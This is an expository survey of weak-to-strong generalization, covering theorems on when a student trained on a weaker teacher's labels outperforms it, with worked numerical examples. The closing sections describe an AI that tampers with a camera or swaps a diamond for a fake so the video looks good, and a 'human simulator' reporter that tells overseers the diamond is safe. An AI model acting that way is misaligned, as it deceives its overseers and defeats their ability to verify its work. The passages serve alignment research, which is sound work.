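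The limit also holds for pretrained features if the output layer starts at zero. It covers Charikar and colleagues' setting too, as long as the teacher and student can both learn the zero function. It doesn't cover a student whose output layer is pretrained, because that student starts from a function that may already be better than the teacher's. A language model fine-tuned from its pretrained weights can therefore exceed the limit.

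### A teacher with too little regularization

In these results, the teacher is as good as its units allow. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher that is weak for a different reason. It has every feature it needs but is trained on few, noisy labels.

Both models are linear and use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss. A larger ridge parameter $\lambda$ pulls the weights closer to zero. The teacher learns from $n_t$ noisy true labels with ridge $\lambda_t$, and the student learns from the teacher's labels on $n_s$ new inputs with ridge $\lambda_s$. With $d$ input dimensions and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best ridge for the teacher is $\sigma^2 d/n_t$.

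Their Theorem 4 gives a formula for the difference between the student's and teacher's errors when $d$, $n_t$ and $n_s$ are all large, and Theorem 5 uses it to determine when the student outperforms the teacher. If the teacher's ridge is at or above its best value, the student never has a lower error. If the teacher's ridge is too small and the student has more labels than inputs, the student outperforms the teacher with any sufficiently small positive ridge. With fewer labels than inputs, the student loses some of what the teacher learned. It can then outperform the teacher only if a further condition holds and its own ridge lies between two limits.

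Suppose the student has unlimited labels, so its weights are the teacher's weights divided by $1 + \lambda_s$. Suppose also that the true weights have a squared length of 1, and that the teacher used no ridge penalty, had three labels per input dimension and faced noise of variance 1. The noise in the teacher's weights then gives it an error of 0.5. A student with $\lambda_s = 0.5$ shrinks all the weights by a third. This reduces the error from noise by more than the error it introduces by shrinking the signal, so the total error drops to 0.33. But a teacher with the best ridge penalty would have had an error of 0.30, so the student only partly corrects the teacher's poor tuning.

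If the student has only half as many labels as input dimensions, Theorem 4's formula implies that it can improve on even an unregularized teacher only if the teacher's error is above about 0.74.

Medvedev and colleagues' students, by contrast, can beat a teacher that has trained perfectly. The difference is that their teacher lacks features that the student has, and that their directions have unequal rates. In Moniri and Hassani's ridge model, the inputs vary equally in all directions, so the student has no slow directions in which to leave the teacher's errors. (They also study students that have learned useful directions in pretraining.)

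### Can the student learn at a better rate?

A model's error often falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern known as a scaling law. If the error is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, a thousand times as many labels make it a hundred times smaller. A student's error could be smaller than its teacher's by a constant factor, or it could fall with a larger exponent, in which case the ratio of the teacher's error to the student's would grow without limit as $n$ increases.

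Ildiz and colleagues had found that in linear regression without ridge, training on another model's labels can't improve the scaling exponent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show that it can if both models use ridge and random features. They assume that the rates and the target's weights both decrease as powers of the direction's rank, with $\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}$ and $\beta_k = k^{-(1+2\alpha r)/2}$. A larger $r$ concentrates more of the target in the fast directions.

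The best exponent that a well-tuned teacher can reach is

$$\frac{2\alpha \min(r, 1)}{1 + 2\alpha \min(r, 1)}$$

and the best exponent for the student is the same. So, as in Moniri and Hassani's model, the student can't surpass a teacher that was tuned optimally, at least in how fast its error falls. But if noise dominates the teacher's error, a student with the right ridge and width can always improve the exponent. In some settings it can also do so when the teacher's main problem is that it has learned too little of the target.

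The improvement can be large. Suppose $\alpha = 2$, $r = \tfrac12$, and the teacher uses so little ridge that it fits roughly as many directions as it has labels. It then fits so much noise that its error doesn't fall as $n_t$ grows. A student with the same number of labels can still reach the best exponent, 2/3, by fitting only about $n_t^{1/3}$ directions.

This doesn't contradict Medvedev and colleagues' limit. A teacher that has fitted this much noise could reduce its true error by scaling its answers down, so it isn't shrinking-optimal.

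In Wu and colleagues' model, the student can improve the exponent only if it effectively fits fewer directions than its teacher, so being larger doesn't explain its advantage. In the example, the student needs only about $n_t^{1/3}$ random features, while the teacher can have as many features as labels. The very wide student in the early-stopping model also fits few directions, because its training stops early.

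Wu and colleagues derive these exponents from an approximate formula for the student's error. They prove the formula is accurate in some of the relevant cases. In simulations, it also closely matched the errors of students trained on artificial data and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

### When should training stop?

Medvedev and colleagues proved a quadratic improvement for linear networks but only an exponent of 1.49 for ReLU networks. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* proves the quadratic improvement for ReLU networks too when the target is a single spherical harmonic, again assuming Gaussian universality. If the target has degree 2 and the teacher has $d^3$ units, the teacher's error is of order $1/d$ and the student's is of order $1/d^2$.

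The paper also works out how the student's performance depends on when training stops. In a ReLU network, the time needed to learn a component of degree $k$ grows like $d^{k+1}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 32 inputs, a component of degree 4 takes roughly a thousand times as long as one of degree 2. If training stops before the student learns components of the target's degree, the student has a large error even if the teacher's error is close to zero. A student that trains for much too long copies the teacher. The student improves on the teacher in a window between these two cases, which ends when the student starts to learn the most complex components that the teacher had enough units to represent.

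If the target mixes several degrees, one stopping time may not suit all of them. Suppose the target is mostly of degree 2, with a degree-4 component that contributes a share of order $1/d^5$ to its mean square. A teacher with $d^5$ units can learn both, and its error is of order $1/d^3$. A quadratic improvement would reduce the student's error to order $1/d^6$, but no stopping time gets it below order $1/d^5$, because by the time the student has learned the degree-4 component, it has also begun to copy the teacher's errors.

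A teacher with only $d^3$ units can't learn the degree-4 component. If that component now has a share of order $1/d$, both models have errors of that order, and the student can improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor. Early stopping can filter out what the teacher added to the target, but the student still lacks the component that the teacher failed to learn.

### Filtering without ridge or early stopping

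Zeinalpour and Najafi's student has the same features and training rule as its teacher, and outperforms it because the student's labels are limited. Moniri and Hassani treat the information lost by a student with few labels as a handicap. The two results differ because they assume different inputs.

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the subspace spanned by the student's labelled inputs keeps equal shares of the teacher's signal and noise. Moniri and Hassani's formula implies that the student then beats an unregularized teacher only if the teacher's error is above 1, which is worse than always answering zero. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the subspace aligns more with those directions, and most of what the student loses is what the teacher learned about the other directions.

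Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate when this helps if the variances follow a power law. Depending on the noise and on how fast the variances decrease, the student can outperform its teacher with any number of labels below the input dimension, only when the number of labels falls within one interval, or only when it falls within either of two separate intervals.

They then give the student more random features than the teacher. Whichever is scarcer, labels or student width, now does the filtering. When labels are scarcer, adding too many eventually destroys the gain. When width is scarcer, more labels help, but the student outperforms the teacher only if its width exceeds a threshold. They also cite a large study of language model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that, past a certain point, more teacher-labelled examples made students overfit to their teachers.

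### A preference without a goal

These students are biased toward some of the functions they can represent, although none of them has a goal. The students that Medvedev and colleagues study are biased toward functions they learn early in training.

This preference comes from the activation and the input distribution, and does not depend on the task. A ReLU network of this kind learns a linear function first, then polynomials of degree 2, then of degree 4. It never learns components of odd degree 3 or higher, because its features don't contain them. With tanh activation, it would learn only odd degrees.

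In the example of two directions, the preference for the fast direction happened to suit the target. Now suppose that the supervisors want $(0, 1)$, which lies in the slow direction, and that the teacher is $(0.5, 1)$. The teacher's error is again 0.25, but now it is in the fast direction. A student that stops at time 5 has learned $(0.497, 0.049)$, which includes nearly all of the teacher's mistake and almost none of the correct answer. Its error is about 1.15, compared with 1 before training.

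| Stopping time | Error with target $(1, 0)$, teacher $(1, 0.5)$ | Error with target $(0, 1)$, teacher $(0.5, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Choosing another stopping time doesn't help. At time $t$, the student's error with the slow target exceeds the teacher's by

$$e^{-0.02t} - \tfrac12 e^{-t} + \tfrac14 e^{-2t}$$

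which is always positive. The student can only approach its teacher from above.

Each of these theories gets its positive results by assuming something that excludes this case:

| Source | Assumption that excludes the slow target |
|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues | The target lies entirely in the $K$ fastest directions, and the student trains long enough to learn all of them. |
| Moniri and Hassani, ordinary ridge | The target points in a random direction and the inputs vary equally in all directions, so no direction is slow. |
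| Wu and colleagues | The target's weights shrink steadily from the fastest direction to the slowest. |
| *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* | For the quadratic result, the target has a single degree and the student trains until it has learned that degree. |

If we apply Medvedev and colleagues' theorem to the slow target with $K = 2$, so that both directions count as fast, it guarantees nothing useful at time 5 because the second term of the bound is 0.91.

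Wu and colleagues' assumption is a matter of degree. With $\alpha = 2$, reducing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.05 spreads the target further into the slow directions, and the best exponent falls from 2/3 to 1/6. A thousand times as many labels would then reduce both the teacher's and the student's error only about threefold.

Zeinalpour and Najafi's general setup allows a target in any direction, so it doesn't exclude the slow case. But a gain would be harder if the target lay along directions in which the inputs rarely vary.

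In these models, the student's preference suits the target only by chance, because nobody chose the features for the task. If the two rates in the example were swapped, the student with target $(0, 1)$ would reach an error of 0.0006 at time 5, and the student with target $(1, 0)$ would do worse than its teacher. Pretraining can change which directions the student learns quickly.

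## Must the student's pretrained features match the intended task?

Pretraining can make a student's preference match the intended target more closely than chance would, because a model that has learned related tasks may favour the directions that a new task needs. Several theories assume this head start. They require different degrees of match, mainly because they differ in what they leave the teacher's labels to determine.

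### A preferred direction with no preferred value

Besides ordinary ridge regression, Moniri and Hassani study a student that has learned one direction, $\hat\beta$, in pretraining. The teacher is the same as before, a linear model trained with ordinary ridge on noisy true labels, and the inputs still vary equally in all $d$ directions. The penalty on the student's weights $\beta$ is now

$$\lambda_s\,\|\Gamma^{-1}\beta\|^2, \qquad \Gamma = I + d\,\hat\beta\hat\beta^\top$$

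If $\hat\beta$ has length 1, this divides the usual penalty along $\hat\beta$ by about $d^2$, so in a large model the penalty on the student's weight in that direction is negligible. The penalty in every other direction stays the same. Training this student is equivalent to training the output layer of a linear network whose fixed first layer amplifies $\hat\beta$.

Let $\zeta$ measure how well the pretrained direction matches the target. It is the absolute cosine of the angle between $\hat\beta$ and the target's weights, so it is 1 if they point in the same or exactly opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. Theorem 8 states that, as the number of dimensions and the numbers of labels grow in proportion,

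$$\text{student's error} - \text{teacher's error} \;\to\; \Delta - \zeta^2 \Delta_\Gamma$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference under ordinary ridge, and $\Delta_\Gamma$ is never negative. The benefit of pretraining therefore grows with the square of the match.

Under ordinary ridge, no student can beat a teacher with the best ridge penalty. In the earlier example, that teacher's error was 0.30. With unlimited teacher labels and the best student penalty for each $\zeta$, the formula gives these errors:

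| Match $\zeta$ | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.303 |
| 0.5 | 0.298 |
| 0.9 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.092 |

A match of 0.5 hardly helps, while a perfect match removes about 70% of the teacher's error. If $\zeta = 0$, the benefit disappears, but the student does no worse than under ordinary ridge with the same penalty. The teacher's error is spread over all $d$ directions, so leaving one irrelevant direction unpenalized passes only about $1/d$ of it to the student.

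A wrong direction is harmless because the student has no preferred value along it. The teacher's labels determine the value, including its sign, so a $\hat\beta$ pointing opposite to the target helps as much as one pointing the same way.

A student could also prefer particular values. Suppose pretraining supplied a full set of weights $\beta_0$, of length 1 like the target's, and the penalty is $\lambda_s\|\beta - \beta_0\|^2$. (This student isn't in Moniri and Hassani's paper.) Let the teacher be the one that used no ridge, whose labels are right on average but whose error is 0.5, and let $\lambda_s$ be 0.5. With unlimited labels, the two kinds of student have these errors:

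| What pretraining supplied, compared with the target | Error if it supplied a free direction | Error if it supplied preferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Perpendicular | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Opposite | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The student with the opposite weights ends up worse than its teacher. Briefly fine-tuning all of a pretrained language model's weights resembles the last column more than the middle one, because the model already gives particular answers before fine-tuning starts.

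### A feature that the teacher doesn't have

In Moniri and Hassani's nonlinear model, the target has an easy part and a hard part:

$$y = \sigma_e(\beta_e^\top x) + \sigma_h(\beta_h^\top x)$$

The directions $\beta_e$ and $\beta_h$ are perpendicular. The easy function $\sigma_e$ has a linear trend, so labels rise or fall on average as the input moves along $\beta_e$. The first step of gradient descent can detect this trend. The hard function $\sigma_h$ has no linear trend. For example, $z^2 - 1$ takes the same value at 2 and at −2, so its rises and falls cancel out.

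Moniri and Hassani give the example of a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Its vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to that language. Logical reasoning is hard to learn, but a student may already have it from pretraining because it is useful in many tasks.

Both models are two-layer networks, and each takes a single gradient step on its first layer. The teacher starts from random weights, trains on true labels, and learns $\beta_e$ but not $\beta_h$. The student starts with $\beta_h$ already in its first-layer weights $W_s$ and trains on the teacher's labels. Theorem 11 states that both $\|W_s\beta_e\|$ and $\|W_s\beta_h\|$ approach positive constants after the student's step, which means the student has learned the easy direction $\beta_e$ from its teacher and kept the hard direction $\beta_h$.

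These norms measure how strongly the first-layer units respond to each direction. How the network uses these responses depends on its output weights, which the model holds fixed. Let $z_e$ and $z_h$ be the input's components along the two directions, and let $h = (z_h^2-1)/\sqrt2$, which has a mean square of 1. The intended target is $z_e + h$, and a rival target is $z_e - h$. Theorem 11 doesn't distinguish between two students that respond to $\beta_h$ equally strongly when one adds $h$ to its answer and the other subtracts it.

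The teacher's labels can't tell the student which use is right either. Since the teacher never learned $\beta_h$, it gives nearly the same label to two inputs that differ only in $z_h$. If the student's output layer also trained on these labels, the best fit would be to ignore $h$. Suppose that the student has learned the easy part perfectly and still has some share of its original use of $h$. The teacher's error is 1, and the student's errors against the intended target are:

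| Share of the original use that remains | Student that adds $h$ | Student that subtracts $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Moniri and Hassani warn that training too long on the teacher's labels can make the student forget $\beta_h$. Stopping early avoids this, but it equally preserves a wrong use of the same feature. Training to convergence on the labels would correct the wrong use only by removing the right use as well.

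### When labels can choose between two uses

The teacher's labels can correct a student's wrong use of a pretrained feature if the teacher has partly learned that feature. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where the target depends only on the input's component along one direction, $v_*$, and has neither a linear nor a quadratic trend. The paper models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most. This doesn't determine the direction's sign, so there are two candidates, and the student starts from whichever fits the teacher's labels better. The teacher's direction is positively correlated with $v_*$, so with enough data the labels select the correct sign.

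However, the labels can't make up for a poor pretrained direction. Theorem 3.5 requires the cosine between that direction and $v_*$ to exceed a threshold $\tau$, with a margin for sampling error. It also requires limits on the teacher's bias and the learning rate. Under these conditions, the student stays close to the target throughout training, and the bound on its squared distance falls from $2 - 2\tau$ towards a floor set by the teacher's bias and the training noise. Since the theorem bounds only the student's distance, it implies a gain only if the teacher is further from the target than that bound.

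For three activation functions that Yao and colleagues tried, the proof works only if the pretrained direction is within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, depending on the function. In simulations, training succeeded at angles up to about 50 degrees. In their setting, a student that started from a random direction could not learn the task even from true labels if the number of labels was only proportional to the number of dimensions.

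Their experiments with language models also suggest that the match matters. They took 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. They froze each network and trained a linear output layer on it to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a teacher of about one billion parameters. The earliest versions failed to beat the teacher. Later versions beat it, and then their accuracy levelled off.

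The students' accuracy tracked how well a linear probe, a simple classifier on the network's internal activations, could read the intended concept. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy ($R^2 \approx 0.90$) and predicted it better than pretraining loss did. This is good evidence that the intended concept must be readable from the student's features, but it doesn't show that it is the only readable concept. Pretraining that makes one concept easier to read may also make rival concepts easier to read.

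### Features that differ from the teacher's

A student can also gain from having different features from its teacher, even if both sets suit the task. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's make from a photograph. The teacher uses the overall design, which takes many features to describe, and the student uses the logo. If noisy training data led the teacher to misclassify some designs, its mistakes have little to do with logos, so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many labels.

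In their model, each network's useful features span a low-dimensional subspace, with dimension $d_T$ for the teacher and $d_S$ for the student. The two subspaces overlap in $k$ dimensions (or the equivalent, if they meet at an angle). The teacher trains on $n$ true labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the student on $N$ labels from the teacher. Assuming normally distributed features, their Proposition 1 gives the part of the teacher's error that comes from the noise, and their Theorem 1 gives the same part of the student's error:

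$$\text{teacher: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_T}{n - d_T - 1}, \qquad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n - d_T - 1}\left(k + \frac{d_S}{N}(d_T - k)\right)$$

In the $k$ shared dimensions, the student copies the teacher's noise no matter how many labels it gets. In the rest of the teacher's subspace, it keeps only a fraction $d_S/N$ of the noise variance. With $d_T = 200$, $d_S = 100$ and 1,000 teacher labels, the student is left with 14.5% of the teacher's variance if 10 dimensions overlap and about half if 90 do.

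The first condition on the features is approximate realizability, which means that the best function of the student's features has an error $\rho_S$ that is small compared with the label noise. The second is that the best function of the teacher's features also has a small error by this standard, so the teacher's labels are nearly right on average and most of what the student has to correct is noise. The student also has enough labels to determine its answer in every direction it can use. A rival target in the student's class therefore does no harm in this model, because it would differ detectably from the labels.

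A mismatch matters as soon as the student's features leave out part of the target. In the example, if $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $n$ is 1,201, the teacher's error from noise is 0.2, and the student's is 0.029 with the smaller overlap. But if $\rho_S$ were 0.3, the student's total error would be at least 0.3, which is worse than the 0.2 of a teacher whose features were complete. Dong and colleagues found a milder version of this in simulations, where the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher when they reduced the label noise to about the size of the two approximation errors.

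### Which of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats

Dong and colleagues' teacher is weak mainly because its labels were noisy. Xue and colleagues also allow for a teacher whose features can't express the target. They measure the prediction gap, which is the average squared difference between the student's answers and those of the same model trained on true labels. In their Theorem 3.8, $y$ is the list of true labels on the student's $n$ training inputs, and

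$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \frac1n\,\big\|P_S\,(I - P_T)\,y\big\|^2$$

$P_T$ keeps the part of the labels $y$ that the teacher's main features can express, so $(I - P_T)y$ is the teacher's error. Applying $P_S$ to this error keeps the part that the student's main features can express. On new inputs, the student repeats only that part, even if its many minor features fit the rest of the error in training.

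In their example, the label $y$ is a normally distributed number with variance 1. The teacher's main feature mixes $y$ with an unrelated random quantity $w$, where $y$ contributes a share $\eta$ of the feature's variance and $w$ contributes the remaining $1-\eta$. The teacher's best prediction is $\eta y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,w$, with an error of $1-\eta$. The student's main feature is $y$ itself, so it drops $w$ and predicts $\eta y$, with an error of $(1-\eta)^2$. With $\eta = 0.6$, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.16, even though the student fits the teacher's training labels almost perfectly.

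The student improves here because its main feature is exactly what the supervisors want. More generally, the theorem about overfitting that this example illustrates assumes that the student would be nearly perfect if it trained on true labels. To see what this assumption contributes, we can leave the teacher alone and change the student's main features:

| Student's main features | Student's error | Error after training on true labels | Prediction gap |
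|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| $y$ and $w$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $w$ only | 1.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A student with both features copies its teacher. A student with only $w$ learns only the teacher's mistake and does worse than a constant answer of zero. The last row has the smallest prediction gap only because true labels wouldn't have helped this student either.

Xue and colleagues also turn the theorem into a measure that needs no labels, the size of $P_S(I - P_T)$. They held the student fixed and varied the teacher in three sets of experiments. In one, 150 small networks taught MolBERT to predict molecular properties. In the others, 22 text-embedding models taught a stronger embedding model, and 28 smaller language models taught Qwen-7B, with all of Qwen's layers trained. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in each set. It can help a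 developer choose between teachers, but it depends only on the two models' features and the inputs, so its value would be the same if the intended target were different.

### Students that learn the feature from the labels

Fine-tuning a language model usually updates all its layers, so the features can change. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can learn a useful feature even without pretraining, if the training data link that feature to the right labels.

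The inputs resemble images made of three patches, two with signals of the class and one with noise. An easy signal always looks the same for a given class, but a hard signal sometimes appears with its sign reversed. The teacher is a linear network, for which the two versions of a hard signal cancel out, so it is right exactly half the time on inputs with only hard signals. The student has ReLU units, which can respond to each version separately, and it could classify every input correctly.

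A condition on the data links the hard signal to the intended target. As in the overlap-density account, inputs with both easy and hard signals must be common enough for the student to learn the hard signal from the teacher's labels.

Oh and colleagues find that the student then improves in one of two ways, depending on how much data it has. When data are scarce, it memorizes the noise patches and fits even the teacher's wrong labels. Theorem 3.4 shows that its test error can still be near-optimal, unless the dataset is so small that memorization harms its performance on new inputs. When data are abundant, the student learns the signals first. Theorem 3.6 shows that its test error can approach zero while it still disagrees with a noticeable share of the teacher's labels, which it has corrected. In simulations, training it further until it fit every label raised its test error back to about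 the teacher's level.

The student in this model has not already learned to use the hard signal in a way that the labels would need to correct. How easily it learns a signal depends on the signal's strength and frequency in the data. A rival signal that was equally strong and frequent would be just as easy to learn.

### A pretrained subspace that contains the target

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start their student between these extremes. It doesn't know the target's direction, but pretraining has narrowed down where to look. The true reward is a sum over many tasks:

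$$r^*(x) = \sum_k r^*_k(\theta_k^\top x)$$

Each task depends on one direction $\theta_k$ in the $d$-dimensional input space. For each task, the student has a group of units and a subspace $V_k$ of only $s$ dimensions that contains $\theta_k$. The teacher is a small network that specializes in a single task, the target task.

The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them in the target task's subspace, and the teacher scores them. According to Theorem 1, a constant fraction of the target units align with the target direction after about $s^{3/2}$ training steps, ignoring logarithms, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace. The number of steps does not depend on the input dimension $d$. With 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, it is roughly 1,400 before constants and logarithms.

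Here the teacher determines the direction, and pretraining only has to supply a subspace that contains it. A competing direction in the same subspace poses little risk, because the theorem requires the teacher's units to be closely aligned with the intended direction. The wrong subspace would be a bigger problem. If the student generated inputs only in a subspace perpendicular to the target direction, all of them would get the same reward on the target task, so the teacher's scores would contain almost no information about that direction.

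The accuracy the theorem guarantees is limited by the teacher's errors, and the theorem doesn't prove that the student becomes better than its teacher at the target task. Awano and Suzuki say the student outperforms its teacher because it learns the target direction while keeping what it knew about other tasks, which the specialized teacher never knew. Proposition 2 guarantees this if the other tasks have sufficiently more units than the target task, or sufficiently less weight in the reward.

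In their simulation with two related tasks, standard fine-tuning did worse than weak-to-strong training. Within 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, target units reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, and units for the other task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. Under standard fine-tuning, the target units had not converged after 20 million steps, and the other units had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction, losing much of their own. Standard fine-tuning used correct labels for the target task, but it drew inputs from all directions and left out a nonlinear transformation of the labels, so the advantage of weak-to-strong training here doesn't come from having a weaker teacher.

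Like Moniri and Hassani's theorem, these results concern the first layer. Awano and Suzuki point out that training the output layer too would drive the output weights of the units for the other tasks to zero, because the teacher's scores contain no signal about those tasks. They suggest penalizing changes from the pretrained output weights, much as developers penalize a language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty would preserve the student's other abilities, along with any pretrained use of its features that the supervisors didn't want.

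### Success with nearly random labels

The match between features and target matters most when the labels contain very little information. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024), by David Wu and Anant Sahai, studies classification with a teacher whose labels become almost random as the problem grows. Both models are linear and fit their training labels exactly, using the smallest possible weights. Both have far more features than labels, and their features vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. The student's high-variance directions suit the target better than the teacher's do.

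Wu and Sahai prove that the student either classifies new inputs correctly or guesses like the teacher, depending on how many labels the teacher gives it. Their proof requires more labels when the teacher's features suit the target less, and fewer when the student's features concentrate more of their variance in fewer favoured directions.

This is consistent with the limit for random-feature students, according to which a teacher barely better than always answering zero can't produce an excellent student. Xue and colleagues' example shows why if we reduce $\eta$ from 0.6 to 0.0009 and change the task to predicting whether $y$ is positive or negative. The teacher's answer is then about $0.0009y + 0.03w$, which has the same sign as $y$ only 51% of the time. The student drops $w$ and answers $0.0009y$, which always has the right sign.

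| | Teacher | Student | Limit for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.9991 | 0.9982 | at least 0.970 |
| Correct signs | 51% | 100% | none |

The student's answer is about a thousand times too small, which makes it almost worthless as a numerical prediction, so the limit on squared error holds easily. But classification depends only on the sign of the answer, so a student that has isolated even a tiny part of the teacher's signal can be right every time.

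The student needs enough labels to find that part, because it misclassifies every input if its estimate of the coefficient, 0.0009, has the wrong sign. With 10,000 labels, the estimate has a standard error of 0.0003 and the right sign 99.9% of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.003 and the sign is right only about 62% of the time.

So the teacher contributes little more than one sign, and the student's features determine what that sign applies to. Suppose the teacher's answers also contained $0.0009r$, where $r$ is a rival feature independent of $y$, and pretraining had led the student to favour $r$ instead of $y$. With enough labels, the student would match the sign of $r$ on every input. It would get the sign of $y$ right half the time, slightly less often than its teacher.

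## When several targets fit the teacher's labels, which one does the student learn?

A student's preference among the functions it can represent matters most when the teacher's labels can't choose between two targets. Suppose the functions $g$ and $h$ give the same answer on every input that training can produce. Every average over those inputs is then the same for both, so

$$d(g, f_T) = d(h, f_T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad d(g, f^*) = d(h, f^*)$$

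The two functions have equal loss, equal misfit and equal measured error, but they may disagree on every other input. A theorem that uses only these quantities can't separate them, and neither can more labels of the same kind. The projection theorem has the same limitation. The function in a convex class that is closest to the teacher is unique only in its answers on the training distribution, so functions that differ only elsewhere count as the same one.

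Targets can also fit the teacher's labels equally well when they disagree on some training inputs, if the teacher only guesses on those inputs. This happened in the overlap-density example with two hard patterns.

Bayes' rule shows what is left to decide the matter:

$$\frac{P(g \mid \text{labels})}{P(h \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid g)}{P(\text{labels} \mid h)} \times \frac{P(g)}{P(h)}$$

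If both functions fit the labels equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and training doesn't change the odds. Neural networks don't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but much of the disagreement about weak-to-strong generalization concerns the last ratio, the student's odds before training on any labels.

### The case for salience

Burns and colleagues are optimistic about that ratio because, they argue, a strong pretrained model should already represent the tasks that supervisors care about. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which of the tasks the student already represents is the intended one, and even flawed labels might do that. In their terms, the intended task is salient to the student.

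If this is right, making a task more salient to the student should improve its performance. Burns and colleagues tested this on their hardest task, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. They first trained the student to predict the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people had preferred, and only then trained it on the teacher's labels. The extra step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They note that some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have leaked some information about quality.

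They also trained linear probes on the student's activations, using true labels for a subset of the language tasks, to check whether the student represented the intended task.

| What they trained on true labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probe on the original student | 72% |
| A probe on the student after fine-tuning on the teacher's labels | 78% |
| The whole student | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the teacher's flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations. A probe on those activations was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers, so the activations contained correct information that its answers didn't reflect.

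Burns and colleagues compare this result to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models trained on biased labels can give very biased answers while still representing the intended concept well. Both results are evidence that the intended concept is present in the model, but they are weaker evidence that the student will use it, because the researchers needed true labels to find the right probe.

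Another of their experiments tested whether correct labels on easy inputs are enough. They trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy, with the right moves as labels. The models improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. But on hard puzzles, rated 2000 or above, the models did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. By contrast, large models trained only on easy language questions often did well across all difficulties.

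### What happens when copying is easy

Burns and colleagues name two ways future models may differ from the ones they tested. Their students had not learned to imitate small language models in pretraining, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. Copying a human supervisor may therefore be more salient to those models than copying GPT-2 was to GPT-4. The pretraining text also contained many examples of people doing the test tasks well, which may have made the right behaviour unusually easy to elicit. For superhuman knowledge, pretraining text might contain no such examples.

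They have some evidence against the second worry. They used AlexNet's labels to train a linear classifier on top of DINO, a vision model pretrained without labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The larger of two DINO students reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels.

Their evidence on the first worry is less encouraging. In one experiment, they took the activations of a GPT-4-family model on science questions and let the teacher use only some of the features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on its teacher. When they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

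A more extreme test added a sentence to every prompt stating the teacher's answer and asking what the student thought. The student could now fit the labels by copying that answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. The student was the same capable model, and the intended task was presumably as salient as before, but an easier function now fitted the labels better. This test is artificial, but it shows that salience is relative, since a student can know the intended task well and still learn something else that is easier.

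Burns and colleagues list several further assumptions that a plan based on their approach would need. One is that pretrained models won't have long-term goals and won't already be deceiving their developers. Another is that concepts such as honesty will be natural enough to future models for supervisors to elicit them. They say researchers still need to validate these assumptions.

### A student that predicts the supervisor

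*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the rival that worries Burns and colleagues most. Its running example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. The system then chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. The video could look good even if the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

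The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output to the network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully where they are unsure.

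Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. In simple situations that person is right, so the two reporters give identical answers. If the diamond is stolen but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

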